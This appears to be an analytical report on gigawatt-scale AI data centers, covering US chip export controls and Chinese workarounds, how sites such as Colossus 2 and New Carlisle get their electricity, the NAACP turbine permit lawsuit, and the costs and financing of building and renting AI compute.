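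Building a gigawatt site with smuggled chips would be hard. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024. A site with a gigawatt of facility power would need about 337,000 B300 chips, or nearly 4,700 racks. Smuggled memory could have a larger effect, but Epoch AI calculates that even ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

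### Renting computing abroad

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that controls on physical exports did not clearly prevent. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says the training may have happened in data centers abroad.

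Malaysia is an important host, particularly the state of Johor, next to Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba in a data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China. If Speedmatrix owned the chips, this capacity would be Singapore's in a count by chip owner and China's in a count by tenant.

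Malaysia has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW, according to figures its trade minister gave in November (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That exceeds the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, but only 55 of the data centers are operating, and not all of them run AI chips. No known site in Malaysia is close to a gigawatt. The world's five largest AI sites are all in the United States, so counting sites by tenant would not give China a gigawatt site either.

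#### The November 2026 rule

A new US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this kind of renting. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says it should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

- Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries.
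- Computing is significant above a *total processing performance* of 12 million, counted across linked data centers.
- Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. Sales to qualifying customers with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report them.
- Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, which gives them until February 17, 2027.

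Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. They would draw around a megawatt, a thousandth of the power of a gigawatt site, so the rule covers practically any data center that could train a large model for a Chinese company.

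The US government also blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies in late November. Malaysia told its data center operators not to host or serve them. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and the effect will depend on how many licenses the US government grants. A strict policy would remove China's best source of advanced chips just as Huawei's memory stockpile runs out.

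### Electricity and construction

Electricity is a much smaller problem for China. McGuire, who strongly supports the controls, accepts that China at least matches the United States in generating it. With plentiful power, an operator can compensate for inefficient chips by installing two and a half times as many megawatts to get the same computing, but it still needs the chips.

The government is also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centers over five years, using at least 80% Chinese technology.

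Evidence on building speed from the measured sites is mixed. The first buildings at Ulanqab took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation. But workers cleared the land for the next four in late 2024, and none was complete by mid-2026. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years from the start of the shell, which is no faster than Amazon's at New Carlisle. A chip shortage could explain some of the delay, since companies have little reason to hurry a building they can't fill. In the district around the Horinger campus, servers reportedly occupy about 76% of the racks.

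### The dispute over the controls

Some observers think that counting chips and sites overstates the American lead. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what three of them saw at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July. They say Chinese developers have learned to manage the chip shortage by training abroad, writing more efficient software and connecting weaker chips into very large systems. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current rack.

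For work that depends on memory speed, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT may give as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the company reportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips, quickly topped the rankings of models with public weights. In July 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which The Next Web describes as a match for the top US models. But Moonshot then had to suspend new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing to serve everyone who wanted the model.

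The disagreement over policy is mostly about the long term. Huang argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected market in which to grow, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so each has a commercial interest in its position. Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs but expects Chinese companies to keep their workarounds even if the United States later relaxes the rules.

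Huawei's output is rising, but Epoch AI expects its chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which weakens Huang's argument. Beijing also turned away most of the H200s it could have had, so looser US rules might not have left Huawei with much more competition. The controls have clearly made a difference to gigawatt sites, however. With free access to Nvidia's chips, companies as large as Alibaba and ByteDance could probably have built one by now.

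## Where does a gigawatt of electricity come from?

Of the two sites with a gigawatt of IT power, Amazon's New Carlisle buys its electricity from the local utility, while SpaceX powers Colossus 2 with its own gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Most US data centers still depend on the public grid. But getting a large grid connection can now take longer than constructing the buildings, so more companies are generating their own power, at least for the first few years.

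### Connecting to the grid

Getting a connection involves five steps, some of which can overlap:

1. The developer sends the utility a *load request* with the location, the power needed and a schedule for increasing it. Preparing one usually takes weeks or months.
2. The utility studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the site even on the worst days. This often takes several months to a year, and longer if many requests affect the same lines.
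3. The utility upgrades the grid, for example with new transformers, circuit breakers or lines. This is usually the slowest step and can take several years.
4. Builders put up a substation at the site, typically in one to two years.
5. The utility tests the connection and switches it on, a step known as energization. Testing takes weeks, but the site may wait years for its full power.

A utility can't start a study until the customer has settled on a plan. In January 2025, xAI wanted to expand Colossus 1, but the head of the Memphis utility told Fortune (2025) that the company had given no formal details and that neither side was ready for a study. By May, xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Satellite images suggest that the second substation was complete a year later.

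Larger grid connections take longer. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis forecast (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), describes utilities that offer a customer 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because transformers and breakers are unavailable. The customer may have to pay large deposits or promise to pay for power even if it doesn't use it, while the utility often faces no penalty for being late.

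Requests for power also pile up because many are for sites that nobody will build. Cleanview counts 333 GW of planned data centers in the United States and 24 GW in operation. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm construction plans. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, had 11,000 MW of requests in July 2025, according to ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026). A year later, TVA (2026) was building 4,120 MW of capacity and evaluating another 3,000 MW.

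New power plants wait in a separate queue. In PJM, the grid region that covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, projects totaling about 57 GW have cleared their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

Texas has tried to use existing power lines more fully. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a site with its own new power plant can connect with a fixed limit on what it draws from the grid. A 1,000 MW site might have a limit of 100 MW, for example. A site without a power plant can connect at full size if the grid operator is allowed to reduce its demand when lines are overloaded.

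### Generating power on site

Most on-site generation uses natural gas, which is relatively cheap and available around the clock. The main options differ in how soon they can start:

- Small gas turbines produce roughly 15 to 50 MW each, and some come on trailers. A company that can rent or buy them used can have power within months. New turbines for conventional power plants take three to four years to arrive, compared with about 18 months for the industry in the past.
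- Combined-cycle plants use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine. They need the least fuel, but in some regions they take four to six years from planning to operation.
- Piston engines and fuel cells come in smaller units that are quicker to install. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.
- Batteries only store electricity. They smooth the sudden swings in an AI site's demand and cover short failures.
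- Nuclear power is mostly an option for later. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW at a site beside the existing Comanche Peak plant in Texas, but won't reach that level until 2032. New reactors will probably take longer.

On-site power generally costs more than grid power, mainly because an isolated site needs its own spare capacity to be reliable. On the grid, hundreds of other power plants can cover for one that fails. Data center operators traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. At many of its newer AI sites, Meta aims for only 99%, which allows more than three days, and installs no backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt, so leaving them out saves about $1 billion at a gigawatt site.

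For AI data centers, getting electricity sooner usually matters more than getting it at a lower price. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports Cleanview's estimate that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year. If on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour, a large premium, a site that uses 6.1 million MWh a year would pay about $300 million more annually, a small fraction of the revenue it would gain by opening a year earlier.

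This is why a company may start on turbines and join the grid later, as happened at Colossus 1. The site had as many as 35 turbines before its substations were ready, and 12 by May 2026. After the switch, the owner can keep the turbines as backup, move them to another site or sell them. Some sites will stay off the grid, though. Meta designed its Prometheus campus in Ohio never to connect to PJM.

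### Colossus 2's power supply

Colossus 2 was too large for the Memphis utility to serve quickly. In May 2025, the utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request. xAI instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines from it to the data center. SemiAnalysis attributes the choice of Southaven to opposition in Memphis, where the local chamber of commerce had said there would be no turbines.

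In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company it could run turbines without air permits as "mobile sources" if they stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months. The company first brought 18. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the company signed in July 2026, gives the arrival date, expected output and retirement deadline of every turbine. Adding them up gives the following totals:

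| Date | Temporary turbines | Expected output (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 364 |
| Early January 2026 | 27 | 505 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 58 | 1,387 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 |
| Early December 2026 | at most 58 | at most 1,429 |
| January 1, 2027 | at most 42 | at most 1,197 |
| Mid-July 2027 | 0 | 0 |

The company shut off the first 11 turbines on the schedule, as SuperTalk reports, and agreed not to bring in more mobile turbines after July 15.

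A permanent plant is supposed to replace the temporary turbines. It will have 41 turbines totaling about 1.2 GW, and the state approved its air permit in March 2026 after about seven months. Supply problems then delayed some of the permanent turbines, so the regulator let 13 of the temporary ones stay past their 12-month limit, until the end of 2026. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the plant was still under construction in late September.

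#### Is there enough power for the chips?

Colossus 2 has an estimated 1,740 MW of facility power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4. The temporary turbines could supply at most 1,429 MW in early December, and less in hot weather. The estimate could still be right, since batteries can cover short peaks and average use is well below capacity. The site's actual peak PUE may also be lower than 1.4. But unless some of the permanent turbines were already running, Colossus 2 probably couldn't have powered everything at once.

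Musk said on December 6 that IT power would double, to about 2.5 GW, within about 30 days. The deadlines also make this doubtful, because from January 1 the remaining temporary turbines and the complete permanent plant would together provide about 2.4 GW, some of which is needed for cooling.

Musk has confirmed an order for five large turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from the South Korean company Doosan. SpaceX's AI division has also asked TVA to supply the campus directly, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. If TVA agrees, Colossus 2 could connect to the grid, as Colossus 1 has.

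#### The permit dispute

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for running turbines without permits. The complaint (NAACP, 2026) covers the 27 turbines installed by the winter. The NAACP says they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It later raised its estimate to more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, probably because the companies had added many more turbines.

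The legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. The company relied on the state regulator, which said it does. The NAACP's lawyers argue that the exemption is for much smaller generators, and that a turbine that can't propel itself is stationary under federal law, even on a trailer. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

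In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security. The judge refused on October 19. On October 30, she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She found that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted, and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court. Her decision lets the case continue but does not shut down the turbines.

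The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum, a year of penalties would total about $1.2 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX slightly more than that every month for computing capacity, so fines alone would be a weak deterrent. An order to install better pollution controls or stop the turbines would matter much more.

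The company says it is removing the turbines quickly and that air quality in the area meets federal standards. Fourteen of the original 69 turbines had catalytic equipment that the manufacturer says meets the limits for the permanent plant. The other 55 relied on water injection, which generally removes less nitrogen oxide.

### New Carlisle's utility supply

Indiana Michigan Power supplies Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which has two dedicated substations, according to ABC57's *The Silicon Prairie*. Amazon didn't have to run a power plant. The utility has had to plan for new data centers, which it expects to use twice as much electricity by 2030 as all its current customers combined, Government Technology reports.

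The site therefore shifts much of the work, and some of the financial risk, to the utility and its other customers. If Amazon used less power than expected, someone would still have to pay for the new plants and lines. Indiana Michigan Power tried to limit this risk in a November 2024 settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer groups. According to EnergyTech's *AEP Indiana Utility Crafts Load Commitment Deal with Major Data Center Players*, the settlement's main condition is that large new customers must make long-term financial commitments.

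In November 2025, the Citizens Action Coalition, which had signed the settlement, asked state regulators to reject the utility's plan to build and buy new power plants for Amazon and Google. The group said the plan would cost more than $7 billion and did not assign 80% of that to the data centers, although state politicians had promised it would, according to Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*.

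### How long a gigawatt takes to build

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that large US sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. None had reached a gigawatt by then, so the end dates were projections. Three sites have since passed that level, according to its later estimates and the usual allowances for cooling:

| Site | Start of construction | Years to 1 GW of facility power | Years to 1 GW of IT power |
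|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 1.1 to 1.3 | at most 1.7 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Stargate Abilene | June 2024 | 2.4 | not reached |

The date for Colossus 2 is a range because the evidence has gaps. Its estimated facility power rose from about 690 MW in April 2026 to more than 1,300 MW in June, so it must have passed a gigawatt between those two estimates. Epoch AI warns that, because of such gaps, its records often miss the exact date. The dates for New Carlisle and Abilene partly depend on assumptions about how long buildings take to start operating once they look finished.

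All three took less time than the slowest projection, but sites that have already finished are bound to be the faster ones. The average time will probably rise as slower projects reach a gigawatt.

Colossus 2 also had a head start because xAI began with an existing warehouse and an old power plant site. Because it had its own turbines, it didn't have to wait for the grid. New Carlisle, which used utility power, took about a year longer, but Amazon started on farmland, so the power supply can't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that data centers and power plants costing $10 billion to $30 billion would take two to three years. New Carlisle fits that estimate, while Colossus 2 took about half as long.

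### How much power will be available

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US data centers to add 21 GW of demand in 2026, rising to 84 GW by 2030. These appear to be yearly additions, because the group also expects sales of on-site power equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. The grid gains only about 15 GW a year of *firm capacity*, the power that planners can count on when demand is highest, and some of that has to serve factories, homes and other customers.

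The firm capacity of new power plants is much smaller than their total capacity. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 GW a year, but solar farms all stop producing around sunset, and batteries run out after a few hours. Planners therefore count only part of this capacity as firm, and that share shrinks as more solar farms and batteries join the grid. Fewer than 10 GW of new gas plants are forecast to open in each of 2026 and 2027.

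Spare grid capacity has so far covered the gap. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect this capacity to run out by 2027, and they expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. The published part of their forecast does not include a figure for on-site power's share in 2026.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities, has a much lower forecast than SemiAnalysis. It expects data centers to use 9 to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5% today. The United States uses about 4,200 million MWh a year, so today's share is about 20 GW on average. With some growth in the national total, EPRI's range for 2030 comes to roughly 45 to 90 GW. SemiAnalysis forecasts 105 GW of added capacity in just two years, 2026 and 2030, which would draw about 74 GW on average at 70% use. That excludes additions in the three years between.

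The remaining difference probably comes from different expectations of how much companies will manage to build. SemiAnalysis starts from individual buildings and expected demand for AI chips, and assumes that on-site power will supply what the grid can't. If turbines, permits or money ran short, EPRI's range would look more realistic. The 2026 figure is more reliable than the 2030 figure because most of the sites opening in 2026 were already under construction when SemiAnalysis made its forecast.

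### Who pays for the electricity system

Data centers pay for the electricity they use, but they can also raise prices for other customers. The clearest example is PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand is high. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027, the maximum the rules allowed. Even at that price, PJM bought only 134,478 MW, about 6,500 MW less than it needed. This capacity costs $16.4 billion for the year, and utilities pass much of that cost on to homes and businesses.

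Data centers are one cause. Another is that PJM changed how it measures the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity many of them could sell. But when supply is this short, each additional gigawatt of demand makes it harder for prices to fall.

Utilities are responding with special tariffs for large customers. In August 2026, TVA raised its rates for data centers and sharply increased what they pay for access to the grid, according to Hardiman's *TVA hikes electric rates on Memphis data centers*. TVA's chief executive said the aim was to protect other customers. TVA plans to spend more than $13 billion through fiscal year 2029 on reliability and new capacity, and protecting those customers depends largely on whether data centers stay long enough to pay their share.

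Technology companies say they can cover these costs themselves. Amazon agreed to pay for any new power plants and lines for a separate group of sites in northern Indiana, TechInformed reports. The local utility, NIPSCO, created a subsidiary to own the plants, which Amazon pays fees to, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Indiana utility to deliver 1.6GWh BESS for Amazon’s data center expansion*. Amazon says this will keep residents' bills from rising. The arrangement is clearer than an ordinary tariff because it links particular plants to the customer that needs them, but it can't fully protect residents if the new demand raises regional prices for fuel or equipment.

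### Local opposition and permits

On-site generation puts less strain on the grid but exposes neighbors to noise and exhaust. Gaffney visited a family in Southaven whose children said the turbines kept them awake, despite a $7 million sound wall. The family didn't think they could afford to move.

Hundreds of people attended a hearing in February 2026 to oppose the permanent plant. The state permit board still approved it unanimously at a meeting nearly three hours' drive away, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced an appeal in April.

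Residents seem to have more influence where local officials decide. In Ohio, Wilmington's planners postponed a decision on an Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", and Lordstown banned future data centers. These decisions can block a site, but developers can often move to a more welcoming town, as xAI did when it put its turbines in Mississippi.

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to shorten their reviews of data center projects that add more than 100 MW of demand. In October 2025, at the Energy Department's direction, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, began work on faster connections for customers above 20 MW. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers at power plants. In June 2026, FERC approved a study process of about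 ten months for some new power plants in PJM.

FERC's changes could shorten the wait for studies, but developers would still need transformers, turbines and, for most on-site plants, an air permit from state regulators. In Southaven, the permit took seven months, and the company was still waiting for some of its permanent turbines more than four months later.

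## What does a gigawatt cost, and who pays for it?

An AI data center with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's model, and recent deals suggest that newer ones cost more. If the chips last five years, the owner needs roughly $8 billion a year in rent to break even. The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 their capital spending exceeded that cash, so more of the money now comes from lenders, outside investors and chip suppliers.

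### The cost of building

Epoch AI divides the $38 billion into $26 billion (68%) for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, including land and electrical connections. The split looks realistic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

At that rate, the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 would cost $47.3 billion. Epoch AI's figure of $47.2 billion for the site comes from the same model, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI uses one rate for every site, regardless of its chips or opening date, so SpaceX may have paid a very different amount.

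Anthropic's recent financing deals are a better test. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, and another $15.2 billion for five data centers with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power. The loans for the buildings average $10.6 million per megawatt and range from $7.7 million to $13.3 million. Developers may also put in their own money, so the model's $12 million per megawatt seems about right. That is the top of the $8 million to $12 million range that ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives for the United States. The same article assumes about $6 million for China.

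The model's estimate for chips may be too low. Anthropic's chips cost up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, a third more than the model's $26 billion. Rising memory prices probably explain part of the difference. Including the buildings, the total would be up to $45 billion per gigawatt.

#### Why published figures differ

Published cost figures range from about $30 billion to more than $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because sources measure power differently. Epoch AI's estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. In November 2025, its estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes switches and storage. Dividing that by 1.14, the usual ratio of IT power to server power, gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimate has barely changed.

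Newer chips also cost more per gigawatt. The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips could cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion. The Information reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion.

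The highest figure is for a campus that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, plans to build for OpenAI in Ohio. Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026) cites an estimate of at least $500 billion. The campus is usually described as 10 GW, so the estimate comes to at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Only 8 GW of that is IT power, which puts the cost per gigawatt of IT power at $62.5 billion or more. The estimate may include power plants, which most other figures leave out.

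### The yearly cost

Suppose the owner of a gigawatt of IT power borrows the full $38 billion at 8% and repays it in equal yearly payments, over five years for the chips and 20 years for the buildings. The payment on each loan is:

yearly payment = loan × interest rate ÷ (1 − (1 + interest rate)^−years)

For electricity, Epoch AI assumes an average PUE of 1.14, 71% utilization and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly cost is then:

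1. Chips, servers and network: $26 billion over five years = $6.5 billion
2. Buildings: $12 billion over 20 years = $1.2 billion
3. Electricity: 1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.6 billion
4. Total: $8.3 billion

Epoch AI's own model arrives at $8.5 billion, including maintenance, staff, taxes and water.

Electricity matters surprisingly little. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a higher bill of $1.3 billion, because it assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that runs at full power all year. Even that would raise the total by less than a tenth. The life of the chips matters far more:

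| Chip life | Depreciation ($ billion a year) | Interest ($ billion a year) | Electricity ($ billion a year) | Rent needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| 5 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 7 years | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 6.8 |

Depreciation here spreads the price of the chips and buildings evenly over their lives, and interest is averaged over each loan. Epoch AI's model gives about $13 billion for a three-year life and $7 billion for a seven-year life.

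Nobody knows yet how long the current chips will stay useful. Alphabet generally assumes six years for its servers. The investor Michael Burry and others argue that companies should assume a shorter life, which would reduce their reported profits. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, finds that rents and second-hand prices have held up well for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago, but it attributes this partly to the current shortage.

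An old chip can also be worth running long after it has stopped being a good investment. Electricity is only about 7% of the rent in the five-year case, so the owner would keep the chips on even if rents fell by 80%, though they would lose most of the money spent on them. At a site that can't get more power, though, the owner may want to replace working chips early, because newer ones do much more computing with the same power.

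#### What tenants pay

SpaceX's contracts suggest that a site can earn much more than it costs. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 439,000 B300s, so the break-even rent of $8.3 billion a year is roughly $19,000 per chip. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, or about $46,000 per chip, although many of those chips are older than B300s. Google's contract works out to about $100,000 per chip a year.

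Because the notice period is so short, SpaceX could count on only six months of rent from Anthropic, or $7.5 billion at the full rate. The chips in the contract probably need about 560 MW of IT capacity, which would cost $21 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The guaranteed rent covers only about a third of that cost.

Anthropic seems to pay much less where it commits for longer. Its lease on the TPU chips runs for five years, and the payments have to repay the $34.5 billion of debt, which would take $8.2 billion a year at an average interest rate of about 6%. Loans on a gigawatt of buildings would add $1.6 billion a year if the developers repay them over ten years, and electricity would add $0.6 billion, bringing the total to about $10 billion a year. At SpaceX's price, the same capacity would cost around $27 billion a year. Anthropic is paying the extra to have the chips immediately and to be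 able to give them back.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald. In January, Wall Street expected about $485 billion of AI spending in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

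In June 2026, Epoch AI compared this spending, plus Oracle's, with *operating cash flow*, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Spending at the five companies was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, though fitting the trends from a different starting date could move the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters.

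In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion, more than the $542.9 billion their operations generated, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Advisor Perspectives (2026) estimates that spending overtook operating cash in the second quarter, slightly before Epoch AI's central estimate.

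The third-quarter results for four of the companies appear below. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. Amazon's figure comes from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Oracle's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters.

| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Planned spending, 2026 ($ billion) |
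|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |

The spending figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but require little cash at first. Some of the money also goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta). One-off payments, including a European fine of $5.2 billion, contributed to Alphabet's negative free cash flow, but it would have been negative without the fine. Negative free cash flow does not mean the companies are short of money. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow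 club* (Phillips, 2026).

The five companies have already cut share buybacks, which return cash to shareholders, to $13.6 billion in the first nine months, from $81.8 billion a year earlier.

### Ways of paying

#### Cash, bonds and shares

Microsoft can still pay from its own cash. Its operations generated $58 billion in the third quarter, and it spent $39.4 billion of that on capital projects, about the price of one gigawatt of IT power. Owning a site outright is simple and lets the company use it as it likes.

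Even so, on October 29 Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in US dollars since 2017. A corporate bond is a loan to the whole company, which has to repay it whether or not a particular data center makes money, so a company with many sources of income can borrow cheaply this way. The five companies issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, Advisor Perspectives reports.

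Oracle has less room to borrow. In July, the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above the level that investors call speculative. S&P cited Oracle's spending and its dependence on a few customers, and Oracle is building largely for OpenAI. Alphabet instead raised $84.75 billion by selling shares. It never has to repay that money, but its existing shareholders are left with a smaller part of the company.

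#### Hyperion

A separate company owns Hyperion, Meta's data center in Louisiana, and leases it to Meta. Meta's partner in this venture is the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta owns 20% of the venture and of a similar one in Texas, according to Fitzgerald. The two projects should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has promised a fifth, or $8.2 billion, leaving $32.8 billion to come from elsewhere. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana.

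Meta can thus use the buildings without paying for them upfront, which makes its capital spending look smaller. It probably pays more in the end, because outside investors expect a higher return than buyers of Meta's own bonds do. The commitment is also easy to miss. FactSet estimates that the five large companies have about $820 billion in lease commitments that do not yet appear as debts in their accounts, mostly for data centers.

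#### The Ohio campus

OpenAI doesn't have the cash to build 8 GW. Under a lease signed in August 2026, SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) says it will start paying for each part only when it becomes available. The first 800 MW should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of power lines.

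SB Energy therefore has to borrow for years before it receives any rent, against a promise from OpenAI, which is still raising money itself. Nvidia made this easier by guaranteeing up to $105 billion for the land, power and buildings behind the first 4.25 GW. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, if OpenAI misses its payments or becomes insolvent and defaults, SB Energy looks for a new tenant or a buyer. If that brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference. OpenAI then has to reimburse Nvidia, though it might not be able to if it is bankrupt.

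The guarantee does not cover the chips. At Epoch AI's rate, servers and networks for 8 GW would cost another $208 billion, and later generations of hardware will probably cost more.

#### Loans secured on chips

In Anthropic's TPU deal, a new company called AI XPV Platform borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. The racks serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. The lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so lending never gets far ahead of deliveries.

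Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the debt:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

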